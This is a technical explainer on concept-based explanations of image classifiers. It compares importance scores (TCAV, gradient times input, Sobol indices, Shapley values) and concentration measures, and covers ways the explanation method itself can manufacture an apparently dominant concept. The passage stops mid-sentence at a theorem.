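# Dominant concepts in class explanations of neural networks, and how to check them

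## What a concept-based explanation of a class consists of

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's decisions using concepts, which are properties that people can name or recognise, such as stripes or a watermark. It gives each concept a number for how much that concept contributes when the network assigns an input to a class. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for every class on a fixed list.

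Older methods explain such a classifier with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. A heatmap shows where the evidence is in the picture but not what it is, as Fel, Picard and colleagues argued in *CRAFT* (2022). People also read heatmaps badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues showed heatmaps to fifty people and asked how much the photograph and the caption printed on it each mattered to the network. Their answers put the two in the right order 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

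ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs that researchers routinely use to train classifiers, includes the class "lemon". *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes four concepts for this class: the texture of the peel, the wedge shape, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90 percent of the lemon pictures.

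However, the bars show only how often each concept ranks first in a picture. A concept could rank first in every picture with 30 percent of the importance if the other three had 25, 25 and 20 percent. The lemon result therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that peel texture is a dominant concept, meaning one that holds more than half of the class's total importance.

An analyst reading a chart like this needs to know whether the concentration is real or an artifact of the method that produced the chart. They also need to know what the chart leaves out, and whether peel texture influences the network's decision or only occurs alongside something that does.

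### Activations, concept vectors and concept scores

A neural network processes a picture through a series of layers, each of which represents the picture as a list of numbers called activations. Near the output of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the list has 2,048 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things, so explanations usually use directions that combine many entries.

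Kim and colleagues introduced the standard method for finding such a direction. For stripes, the analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV), is at right angles to that boundary and points from "not striped" towards "striped". The network needs no retraining. For the class "dumbbell", thirty search-engine pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

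A new picture's concept score measures how strongly the concept appears in it. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the picture's activations by the concept vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

Whoever chooses the examples for a concept vector also names it, but the vector may well capture something other than the named concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked striped pictures by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top pictures showed pinstripes. Even random pictures produce a vector, though it is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only the concepts whose effect on the class stays consistent.

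### Explaining a trained network in two steps

People who choose concepts by hand cannot find one they did not think to test. Later methods extract the concepts from the network's activations and then score their importance. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that the best-known of these methods are variants of a single procedure.

For the extraction, the analyst runs n pictures of a class through the network up to the chosen layer and stacks their activations into a matrix A, with one row per picture and one column per activation. An algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

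A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U holds one picture's concept scores. The approximation treats a picture's activations as a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by the picture's score for that concept. The algorithm chooses U and V to minimise the squared difference between the approximation and A, under a constraint that depends on the method. K-means clustering allows each picture exactly one concept. Principal component analysis requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in U or V, so concepts can be added but not subtracted.

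CRAFT, the method of Fel, Picard and colleagues, uses the non-negative version on small crops of pictures. It takes all the pictures that the network assigns to the class, even wrongly, because the aim is to understand the network rather than the human labels. A person then names each concept by looking at the crops that score highest for it. For "chain saw", two of the six concepts appeared to be parts of the saw (the engine and the blade), and the other four appeared to be a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

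The approximation is loose. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured its relative error on the last layer of a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, where zero would be a perfect reconstruction. The error was 0.57 for the non-negative version, 0.54 for principal component analysis and 0.66 for K-means. The chart has no bar for whatever the concepts fail to reconstruct.

Extracting a concept also doesn't show that the network uses it to make decisions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. Grass may be important for reconstructing the activations, and so have a column in V and a high score in U, but the later layers may not use it when they compute the score for "St Bernard".

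The importance step is meant to detect this. It passes the reconstructed activations UVᵀ through the rest of the network, varies the concept scores and measures how much the class score changes. If changing the grass score doesn't change the "St Bernard" score, grass gets a short bar, even if the picture contains a lot of it. Importance formulas vary the concept scores in different ways (one makes a tiny change, another removes the concept entirely) and can rank the same concepts differently.

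### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concept scores from the input and then computes the class from those scores, usually as a weighted sum. The weights in the final layer are the explanation of the class, so there is no need to estimate each concept's importance afterwards.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, build such models from networks that are already trained. They extract concepts from a network's activations and have a language model name each one and label up to about a thousand pictures for it. They then train one layer to predict the concepts and a final layer to predict the class. The resulting weights are easy to read. For example, "modem" and "radio" share concepts for ports, switches and antennas, but indicator lights count toward "modem" and control knobs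 toward "radio".

For a single picture, each concept contributes its score times its weight. In one photograph of a skin lesion, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and misclassified the lesion as basal cell carcinoma. When the researchers set that concept's score to zero, the model predicted the correct class. This is a single example, but it shows that a readable final layer can let people trace an error to a concept and correct it.

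The weights exactly explain only the bottleneck model, which is a different model from the original network and usually a less accurate one. On ImageNet, a bottleneck model in which about five concepts on average covered 95 percent of the contributions to a class classified 72.18 percent of pictures correctly, against 76.15 percent for the original network. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the part that turns pixels into concept scores remains a black box. A score labelled "antenna" may carry information about the class that has nothing to do with antennas, a problem that researchers call leakage.

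### One picture and the whole class

Local importance is a concept's contribution to the model's output for one input. Class importance is its contribution to a class, aggregated over many inputs. For bottleneck models, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) defines class importance as the weight from concept to class, and local importance as that weight times the input's concept score. A high concept score alone does not establish either kind of importance. For example, a photograph of a bird can score very high on "black back" while the weight from that concept to the predicted species is close to zero.

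A class chart can mislead an analyst about individual pictures. Fel, Boutin and colleagues looked at pictures that the network wrongly classified as lemons. It misclassified an orange because of the peel texture that oranges and lemons share, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. Someone who had seen only the class chart would probably blame the peel for both errors. The chart also doesn't show how reliable each concept is. When the pile of round yellow objects was the leading concept, the network classified only 40 percent of the pictures correctly.

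A ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the decision to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. Both concepts belong, in a way, to the class "shovel". Ski pants do because people tend to wear them when they shovel snow off their driveways.

Class importance usually refers to a concept's effect on the score of one class, but a classifier picks the class with the highest score. A concept that raises the scores for "beagle" and a similar breed by the same amount is important to both classes but doesn't help tell them apart. In an ordinary class chart, it can have as tall a bar as a concept that does. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) proposes a measure for pairs of classes that adds a concept's support for one class to its suppression of the other, and reports the two parts separately.

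### What the model uses and what is a good reason

Whether a model uses a dominant concept is easily confused with whether that concept is a sound reason for the model's decision. Experiments on the model can answer only the first question, because the second depends on facts about the things being classified, such as lemons.

A driver is a concept whose change, with all else held fixed, changes the model's output. A correlate varies with the output without changing it. A shortcut is a driver that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use, which makes it a bad basis for the model's decisions. Peel texture could be a sound driver of "lemon". It could be a shortcut, if the training photographs showed peel in some way that photographs elsewhere do not. Or it could be a correlate, if the network responds to the colour yellow and the texture only tends to appear with it.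 The bar chart might look the same in all three cases.

Watermarks are the best-documented shortcuts. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, an older image classifier, came to use these characters as evidence for "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found outputs for particular classes that were sensitive to watermarks. It also cites an earlier finding that performance fell by 10.6 percent on average when researchers added transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures.

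*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding a watermark to every picture in a clean test set shifted the network's predictions towards the class "rook". An explanation that gave the watermark a tall bar for "rook" would be accurate, even though the network is wrong to rely on the watermark.

A shortcut can cause errors without dominating a class. In PASCAL VOC 2007, another photograph collection, 15 to 20 percent of the horse pictures carry a watermark, and classifiers have learned to use it. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) recreated the situation by adding watermarks to 10 percent of the horse pictures in a training set of horses and zebras. In one picture, altering only the watermark changed the prediction from horse to zebra. A concept that matters only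 where it appears, and appears in a tenth of the pictures, is unlikely to rank first in a class chart, but it can still decide the predictions for those pictures.

Correlates are harder to demonstrate, because the experimenter has to know what the network ignores. Kim and colleagues came close with the captions mentioned earlier. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. In one version the word always matched the picture, so a network could have sorted the pictures by the words alone. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high, so the photograph had mattered more than the word. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption. The perfect correlation in the training data therefore did not determine what the networks used, which differed between the two classes.

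A vector named after a concept can also respond to things that correlate with that concept. Aysel and colleagues built a bottleneck model for 200 bird species that computes its scores from concept vectors, and checked whether the most important concept for each decision was present in the picture. Among correctly classified pictures, it was present about 55 percent of the time. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat", so that vector's contribution to the decision came from something else. They attribute the problem partly to concepts that occur together in nature. Hooved animals, for example, also tend to have four legs and stand in grass, so a "hooves" vector can respond to a cow whose feet are out of sight.

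The figure probably overstates how often the names were wrong, though it is unclear by how much. Aysel and colleagues describe ranking contributions by magnitude, and a negative score times a negative weight can also make a large contribution. For example, the lack of a white throat is a fair reason to call a black-throated bird a redstart.

Judging whether a concept that drives a prediction is a good reason for it requires knowledge from outside the model. *ConceptScope* (2025) gets some of this knowledge from the dataset. It scores how necessary and how sufficient each concept is for recognising a class, uses the scores to separate target concepts from context, and marks a context concept as bias when its strength in that class is at least one standard deviation above the mean. This gives a list of likely shortcuts but doesn't show that any particular network uses them.

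Sometimes only an expert can judge whether a concept should matter to a class. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Its predictions of the mild grade were sensitive to aneurysms, which are a sign of the disease at a more advanced grade. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on aneurysms for the mild grade.

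## Computing a class's concept importance and measuring how concentrated it is

To find out whether peel texture dominates the class "lemon", an analyst has to score each concept in each picture, combine each concept's scores across the class and measure how uneven the totals are. Each step has several standard methods, and the choice of method can change whether the analyst finds a dominant concept.

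A small example with invented numbers shows where the disagreements come from. Suppose the last layer of a network computes the lemon score by multiplying each concept score by a fixed weight and adding up the products. For one picture, the values are:

| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peel texture | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Wedge shape | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pile of round yellow objects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
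| Green objects on a tree | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The lemon score is 10, and peel texture supplies 60 percent of it.

### Scoring each concept

The first importance score for concepts was TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with concept vectors. It uses the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class score changes when a picture's activations move slightly along the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which this rate is positive:

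TCAV = (pictures of the class with a positive directional derivative) / (all pictures of the class)

In the example, the directional derivative for each concept is its weight. All four weights are positive and the same in every picture, so all four concepts have a TCAV score of 1.0. Peel texture would still score 1.0 if its weight were 0.001. A concept that lowers the class score in every picture has a TCAV score of 0, however strong its effect. TCAV therefore measures how consistently a concept raises the class score. Converting the four scores into shares would give each concept 25 percent.

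Gradient times input measures the size of the effect. It multiplies the picture's score for a concept by the rate at which the class score changes with that concept score:

importance of concept i = uᵢ × ∂y/∂uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the concept score and y is the class score. In the example, this gives the contributions 6, 2, 1 and 1. The derivative alone would rank green objects equal to peel texture, because both have a weight of 2, even though the picture contains little green. The derivative also depends on the length chosen for the concept vector, which is arbitrary. Doubling the length halves the concept score and doubles the derivative, but their product stays the same.

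Several other formulas agree with gradient times input when the concepts come from the layer just before the output, because the class score is then a weighted sum of the concept scores. Occlusion, which removes one concept and records how far the class score falls, gives 6, 2, 1 and 1 again. Integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from zero to the actual concept scores, gives the same shares. VarGrad, however, gives zero for every concept, because it uses the variance of the derivative under small random changes and the derivative is constant.

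Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and a method called RISE are all optimal at this layer under three tests that remove or add concepts. However, RISE produces very different shares. It keeps one concept intact, shrinks the others at random and averages the resulting class scores. In the example, the importance scores become 8, 6, 5.5 and 5.5, so peel texture's share is only 32 percent. RISE is still optimal because two of the tests depend only on how a method ranks the concepts, and adding a constant to every importance score doesn't affect the third. A good result on these tests therefore supports a method's ranking of the concepts but not the shares it gives them.

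CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect the variation in its output. Fel, Picard and colleagues chose them because derivatives describe only tiny changes and tend to be noisy, especially far from the output. The method multiplies each concept score by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask. A mask of 0 removes the concept and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged. The method repeats this many times and records how the class score varies:

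total Sobol index of concept i = (expected variance of y when only mask i varies) / (variance of y when all masks vary)

The index is a share of variance, and variance grows with the square of a contribution. When the class score is a sum and the masks are independent and identically distributed, the index is the squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. For peel texture, that is 36 / (36 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 86 percent. The other three concepts have about 10, 2 and 2 percent.

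Squaring can make one concept dominant even when none dominates the contributions. If four concepts contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, the largest supplies 40 percent of the class score but 53 percent of the variance. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that subtracts 6 from the class score has the same index as one that adds 6. When concepts interact, the total indices sum to more than 100 percent, because the variance of each interaction is counted in the index of every concept involved. The analyst then has to divide each index by the sum of the indices to get importance shares.

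Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, apply them to concepts in a method called CONE-SHAP. They cut a picture into segments and define the value v(S) of a set of segments as the amount by which the class score falls when they remove the set. The Shapley value of segment i is:

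φᵢ = (1/N) × Σₖ [average of v(S) − v(S without i) over all sets S of size k that contain i]

N is the number of segments, and k runs from 1 to N. The Shapley values of all the segments add up to the value of the whole set, so the method divides the whole class score among them. The same formula works with concepts in place of segments. In the lemon example it gives 6, 2, 1 and 1, because each concept adds the same amount whichever others are present.

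Shapley values differ from gradient times input when concepts depend on each other. Li and colleagues give the example of a guitar, whose strings matter but don't distinguish it from a violin unless the body is also visible. Suppose the strings and body together add 10 to the guitar score but add nothing separately, and a player's hand adds 6 by itself. Removing either the strings or the body loses all 10 points, so occlusion gives 10, 10 and 6 and ranks the hand last. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6, which rank the hand first. Both rankings are valid because occlusion measures how much the score drops without a concept, while Shapley values measure a concept's fair share of the score.

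Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each added segment and a picture in CONE-SHAP has more than a hundred segments. The method therefore considers only a segment's neighbours, which are the segments next to it and those in the same concept. It samples five of them and calculates the Shapley value within that group. This misses any interaction between distant segments of different concepts.

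### Combining the scores across a class

TCAV already gives a score for the whole class. For the other methods, the analyst has to combine each concept's local importance across many images.

Positive and negative effects cancel in a plain mean. If a concept adds 5 to the class score in half of the pictures and subtracts 5 in the other half, its mean importance is zero. The mean absolute value is 5, which shows that the network uses the concept, but not the direction of its effect.

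For text classifiers, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) calculates gradient times input for every text that the model assigns to a class and takes the largest value as the concept's importance to that class. Taking the maximum makes the result depend on the single most extreme input.

Prevalence is the fraction of pictures in which a concept ranks first, such as the 90 percent for peel texture. It can greatly exaggerate concentration, because a concept can have a prevalence of 90 percent even if it holds only 34 percent of the importance in those pictures and two others hold 33 percent each.

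Prevalence can also hide the most important concept. Suppose one concept supplies 40 percent of the class score in every picture, and two others supply the remaining 60 percent, each in half of the pictures. The first concept has the largest average share, 40 percent against 30 percent for each of the others, but its prevalence is zero because it never ranks first.

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose that a class has 100 pictures, that the 6-2-1-1 contributions hold in all of them, and that ten also have a watermark that contributes 15. The figures for the mean absolute value and the maximum are shares of the total over all five concepts:

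| Rule | Peel texture | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 52% | 13% |
| Maximum | 24% | 60% |
| Prevalence | 90% | 10% |

Peel texture is the dominant concept by mean absolute value, while the watermark is dominant by maximum. An analyst looking for shortcuts needs to see both measures, because the mean describes the class as a whole and the maximum reveals a concept that is rare but decisive where it appears.

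As with the maximum, pictures without a concept don't lower its class score in CONE-SHAP, which averages the Shapley values over all the segments that belong to the concept. If the watermark were a single segment in each of its ten pictures, it would score 15 and have the tallest bar.

The same average also lowers the scores of large concepts relative to small ones. Li and colleagues add up the scores of a concept's segments for a single picture, but average them for the class. If a jeep's body consists of ten segments worth 0.1 each and its front window is one segment worth 0.5, the body is twice as important as the window in the picture but has a fifth of the window's score for the class.

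A concept's importance also depends on whether the analyst averages its contributions or its shares. Suppose peel texture supplies 18 of 20 points in one picture and 1 of 5 points in another. Averaging the contributions first gives it 76 percent of the total, while averaging the two shares gives 55 percent. Averaging contributions gives more weight to pictures with high class scores, while averaging shares treats all pictures equally.

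A concept's contribution also depends on what a score of zero means. In CRAFT, zero means that the concept is absent. De Santis and colleagues shift and rescale the concept scores in their bottleneck models so that each concept's average score over the training pictures is zero. A concept that appears at its average strength therefore contributes nothing, and an absent concept can make a large negative contribution. So importance shares from the two methods aren't directly comparable, even if both multiply score by weight.

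### Measuring how concentrated the importance is

The simplest measure is the top share, which is the leading concept's share of the total importance. It shows whether the class has a dominant concept, but not how the remaining importance is distributed. A class with two concepts at 60 and 40 percent has the same top share as a class with one concept at 60 percent and forty at 1 percent each.

The equivalent number of concepts takes all the shares into account:

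equivalent number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here pᵢ is the importance share of concept i. If k concepts share the importance equally, the equivalent number is k. For shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, it is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4, so the class is as concentrated as one that uses between two and three equally important concepts.

If the equivalent number is below 2, one concept must have more than half of the importance, and if it is 4 or more, no concept can. Between 2 and 4, the analyst has to check the top share. The example's value of 2.4 is in this range, as is the value for a class with shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent, which has no dominant concept.

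The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every pair of concepts:

Gini = (sum of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2n)

It is 0 when all n concepts have equal shares, and its maximum is (n − 1)/n. For the contribution shares in the example, it is 0.4 out of a possible 0.75.

The weakness of the Gini index is that it depends on how many concepts the analyst includes. Adding six concepts with no importance raises the example's index from 0.4 to 0.76, although the network hasn't changed. The equivalent number stays at 2.4. A high Gini index also doesn't show that a single concept dominates. If two concepts out of a hundred each have half of the importance, the index is 0.98.

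*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) applies the Gini index to nodes rather than classes. Its bottleneck model merges related concepts into eight nodes, then computes the classes from them. The index measures how concentrated the Shapley values are within each node. This shows whether a node relies on a few concepts, but it can't establish whether one concept dominates a class, because the class may draw on several nodes.

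All of these measures inherit the disagreements between the importance scores. The table compares the results for the same picture and the same four concepts:

| Importance score | Shares (%) | Equivalent number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.0 | 0 |
| RISE | 32, 24, 22, 22 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input; Shapley | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Sobol | 86, 10, 2, 2 | 1.3 | 0.64 |

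A similar gap appears on real networks. Li and colleagues measured the entropy of the importance shares of the top five concepts for ImageNet classes. With five concepts, entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, at 1.61. ACE, an earlier method that ranks concepts by TCAV, had an entropy of 1.59, so its five shares were nearly equal. CONE-SHAP had 1.26. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives another kind of equivalent number, about 4.9 for ACE and 3.5 for CONE-SHAP.

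Li and colleagues treat low entropy as a merit because it makes the concepts easier to tell apart. That is reasonable for readability, but a method can then do well on this criterion by producing concentrated charts, whether or not the network's decisions are concentrated.

### Counting concepts in bottleneck models

Bottleneck models have two measures of their own, which count concepts instead of comparing shares. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, introduced the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer:

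NEC = (1/C) × Σ over classes of (number of concepts with a nonzero weight for that class)

C is the number of classes. Srivastava and colleagues wanted to limit the number of concepts per class, partly because a final layer that can use many concepts may classify well even when the concepts are random. They also wanted explanations that a person could read in full, and suggested a limit of five.

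NEC counts nonzero weights regardless of their size. The lemon class in the example has four, and it would still have four if peel texture supplied 97 percent of the class score and the other three concepts supplied 1 percent each. NEC is also an average over classes. If one class uses a single concept and another uses nine, their NEC is 5, the same as for two classes that use five each. An analyst interested in one class needs the count for that class.

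A chart that leaves out the smaller bars can hide concepts that affect a model's decisions, and a low NEC reduces this risk. Srivastava and colleagues took bottleneck models for 200 bird species and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49, 81 and 98 percent of the predictions in three models built by earlier methods without a limit on NEC, but only 0.12 percent in their own model, which was trained with an NEC of 5. For the first three models, a chart of the top five concepts would have been misleading.

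Leaving out small bars can also make a concept look more dominant than it is. Poché and colleagues show only concepts whose normalised importance is above 0.05 for at least one class. Some of their explanations have 500 concepts, so this keeps them readable, but an analyst has to calculate the shares before dropping any concepts. If one concept has 30 percent of the importance and seventy others have 1 percent each, a 5 percent cutoff leaves a single bar, and recalculating the shares afterwards would give that concept 100 percent.

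The Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which De Santis and colleagues proposed as a generalisation of NEC, does take size into account. For each picture and class, it ranks the concepts by the absolute value of their contribution. It then counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach a chosen fraction τ of the total, called the coverage level:

NCC(τ) = average over pictures and classes of the smallest κ for which c₁ + … + c_κ ≥ τ × (c₁ + … + c_K)

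Here c₁ is the largest absolute contribution, c₂ the second largest and so on, and K is the number of concepts in the model.

In the example, the running totals are 60, 80, 90 and 100 percent. The count is four concepts at τ = 0.95, the level De Santis and colleagues use in their experiments, but three at τ = 0.9 and one at τ = 0.6, so an NCC means little without its coverage level.

At high coverage levels, NCC mostly reflects the small contributions. If one concept supplies 60 percent of a class score and forty others supply 1 percent each, 36 concepts are needed to reach 95 percent, even though one of them is dominant. To test for dominance directly, the analyst can set τ just above 0.5, so that the count for a picture is 1 only if a single concept supplies more than half of the total.

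NCC is designed to measure single decisions. De Santis and colleagues point out that an NEC of 5 limits a model with three classes to at most 15 concepts. That may be too few for a varied class. For example, pictures of peeled pineapples and pictures of pineapples growing in a field need different concepts. NCC allows a class to use many concepts as long as each decision uses only a few.

For the same reason, a class with a low NCC can still rely on many concepts. For example, a class might have twenty equally common kinds of picture, with a different concept alone determining the decision for each kind and making the same total contribution each time. The NCC would be 1, but the equivalent number for the class would be 20, because no concept dominates across the whole class.

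The standard formula also averages over all the model's classes, including those the picture doesn't belong to. On ImageNet, 999 of the 1,000 counts for each picture concern other classes. De Santis and colleagues note that one can instead count only the contributions to the predicted class, which is better for explaining decisions. To study lemons, the analyst should also restrict the average to lemon pictures.

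### Which score and measure to use

To check whether one concept dominates a class, the best starting point is gradient times input at the last layer, combined over the class by mean absolute value. This method is easy to interpret because each picture's values add up to the part of the class score that the concepts explain. The analyst should report the top share and the equivalent number together, along with the plain mean, which shows whether the leading concept raises or lowers the class score.

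At earlier layers, where concepts can interact, Shapley values are the better choice if the explanation has few concepts. CONE-SHAP approximates them because it uses a hundred or more segments per picture, and testing every possible set of segments would take too much computation. Six concepts have only 64 possible sets, so the analyst can calculate their Shapley values exactly by running the rest of the network 64 times for each picture.

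Sobol indices help find the concepts whose variation changes the class score most, including through interactions. Fel, Picard and colleagues found that the indices ranked concepts better than TCAV in tests that removed or added concepts. But a bar of 86 percent in a Sobol chart means 86 percent of the variance, and the analyst should label it as variance. For a single picture whose class score is a sum of concept contributions, taking the square roots of the indices and rescaling them recovers the contribution shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent.

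TCAV suits questions about a concept the analyst has chosen in advance, such as whether stripes consistently raise the score for "zebra", but it shouldn't be used to calculate importance shares.

The maximum is more informative than the mean for finding shortcuts that affect only some of the pictures, but a single odd picture can produce it, so the analyst should inspect the pictures behind it. Prevalence helps sort the pictures into groups with different leading concepts, but the analyst should read it alongside the average share.

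NCC at a stated coverage level is better for comparing how concisely two bottleneck models explain single decisions. NEC is better for checking whether a person could read every concept a class uses. The Gini index is reliable only for comparing explanations with the same number of concepts.

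## Checking whether the explanation method produced the dominance

Suppose an analyst has chosen a suitable score and measure and finds that peel texture accounts for 60 percent of the importance for "lemon". The network may depend that heavily on peel texture, but the figure can also come from how the explanation method fits its weights, how it labels the concepts, which concepts are on its list or which pictures it uses. The analyst can test for all of these without retraining the network.

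### Penalties that concentrate the weights

The final layer of a bottleneck model has one weight per concept and class. Developers usually train this layer with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Srivastava and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues both use the elastic net, which combines two penalties:

penalty = λ × [α × (sum of |w|) + (1 − α) × (sum of w²) / 2]

The sum of absolute weights is the L1 penalty, and the sum of squares is the L2 penalty. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and α sets the mix of the two. De Santis and colleagues use α = 0.99, which is almost pure L1.

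The mix of L1 and L2 penalties matters when two concepts carry the same information. Suppose "peel texture" and "dimpled skin" are both in the list and have the same score in every picture. The class score then depends only on the sum of their weights. If that sum has to be 2, the weights could be 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. The squares add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so an L2 penalty splits the weight equally. The absolute values add up to 2 either way, so an L1 penalty is the same for both splits.

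Under the L1 penalty, a small difference in scale breaks the tie. If the scores for dimpled skin are 5 percent larger than those for peel texture, a weight of about 1.9 on dimpled skin has the same effect as a weight of 2 on peel texture, so the penalty is smallest when dimpled skin gets all the weight. In the elastic net, the difference needed to push the weight on peel texture to zero depends on α. The scores for dimpled skin would have to be twice as large at α = 0.5, but only about 2 percent larger at α = 0.99.

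Srivastava, De Santis and their colleagues rescale the concept scores to the same variance before training, which removes differences in scale. Real concepts are rarely exact copies of each other, but when two are nearly identical, a penalty that is mostly L1 tends to give the weight to whichever predicts the class slightly better in the training data.

How the method divides a contribution between two similar concepts can decide whether a class has a dominant concept, even though the model's predictions stay the same. In the earlier lemon example, the contributions were 6, 2, 1 and 1. If peel texture and dimpled skin share the 6 equally, the largest share is 30 percent and the equivalent number of concepts is 4.2. If one of them gets all 6, its share is 60 percent and the equivalent number is 2.4.

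An L1 penalty can also make one concept dominate without duplicates. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated, rescaled concepts and a squared-error loss, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. Subtracting 1 from weights of 6, 2, 1 and 1 leaves 5, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the leading concept's share of the weights from 60 to 83 percent. Classifiers use a different loss, so the reduction isn't exactly equal across weights, but small weights still shrink proportionally more than large ones.

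To check for duplicates, the analyst can group concepts whose scores rise and fall together across pictures, and add up the contributions within each group before calculating shares. Comparing the concepts' names isn't enough. De Santis and colleagues merge two concepts when a language model's numerical representations of their names have a similarity above 0.98, which catches different wordings of one phrase but could easily miss duplicates such as "peel texture" and "dimpled skin".

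The analyst can check the effect of the penalty by refitting the final layer with a weaker penalty and a lower α, and by measuring how much accuracy the sparse version loses. On 200 bird species, De Santis and colleagues' model classified 73.7 percent of pictures correctly at an NCC of 5, and 74.2 percent on average across six NCC levels from 5 to 30. The figures for label-free CBM, an earlier method that takes its concepts from a language model, were 58.1 and 71.1 percent. A sparse chart of the label-free model therefore leaves out concepts that a less restricted version needs for many of its correct answers.

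Sparse layers are still worth using because they keep explanations readable and block one of the main routes for leakage. However, a sparse and accurate model may not be using the concepts named in its explanations.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested this assumption on bird photographs for which people had marked 312 attributes as present or absent. One model scored the attributes with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, and then switched most of them off for each picture. It classified 76.4 percent of the birds correctly with about 14 active attributes per picture, but only 18 percent of these matched the human labels. Another model, trained on the human labels to score attributes, had similar accuracy (77.5 percent) and slightly fewer active attributes, but 54 percent of them matched.

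The comparison probably favors the second model, because it was tested against the same kind of labels it had learned from. De Santis and colleagues note that a single non-expert judged each attribute, so the labels are also noisy. Still, accuracy and sparsity alone wouldn't have revealed that the two models differed. Sparsity in this experiment means few active concepts per picture, not few weights per class, and increasing it generally made the active concepts more accurate. The result therefore supports checking the concepts in a sparse model rather than avoiding sparsity.

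### Concepts that stand in for the class label

A dominant concept can also be a stand-in for the class label. VLG-CBM, the bottleneck model of Srivastava and colleagues, is vulnerable to this because of how it labels its training pictures. A language model lists visual features for each class, and an object detector then looks for those features only in pictures of that class, which saves computation. But if a feature is listed for only one bird species, all of its positive examples are pictures of that species, so a model that learns to detect the feature has more or less learned to detect the species.

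De Santis and colleagues showed this problem by replacing every concept name with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". On the 200 bird species, the model was still nearly as accurate as the original network while using only one or two nonsense concepts per decision (an NCC of about 1.5). A model with the real concept names did equally well. A chart of either model would probably show a dominant concept for many species, but that dominance would come from the labelling procedure.

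The detector then looked for every concept in every picture. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names, and the models again needed more concepts to become more accurate. With few concepts per decision, the real names did slightly better than the random ones.

Labelling concepts without regard to class therefore removes this effect, but not all leakage. De Santis and colleagues' own model labels each concept using pictures chosen from across the classes. It clearly beat a version with random words when each decision used three to five concepts, but the random words did about as well when it used ten or more.

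An analyst can first check which pictures the labelling procedure examined for the dominant concept. Positive examples may appear in only one class because the feature is unique to that class, but it is a problem if nobody looked for the feature in other classes. A stronger check is to rebuild the bottleneck with random words, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. If accuracy and the top share barely change, the original chart provides little evidence about the named concepts.

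### Why random concepts can work

Random words do well in large bottlenecks for a different reason, which Srivastava and colleagues explain with a theorem. Suppose a network represents each picture with d activations and computes a class score as a weighted sum of them, with weights w. Now insert k concepts whose vectors consist of random numbers, and train a new final layer on the concept scores. On average, the squared error in reproducing the original class score is at most:

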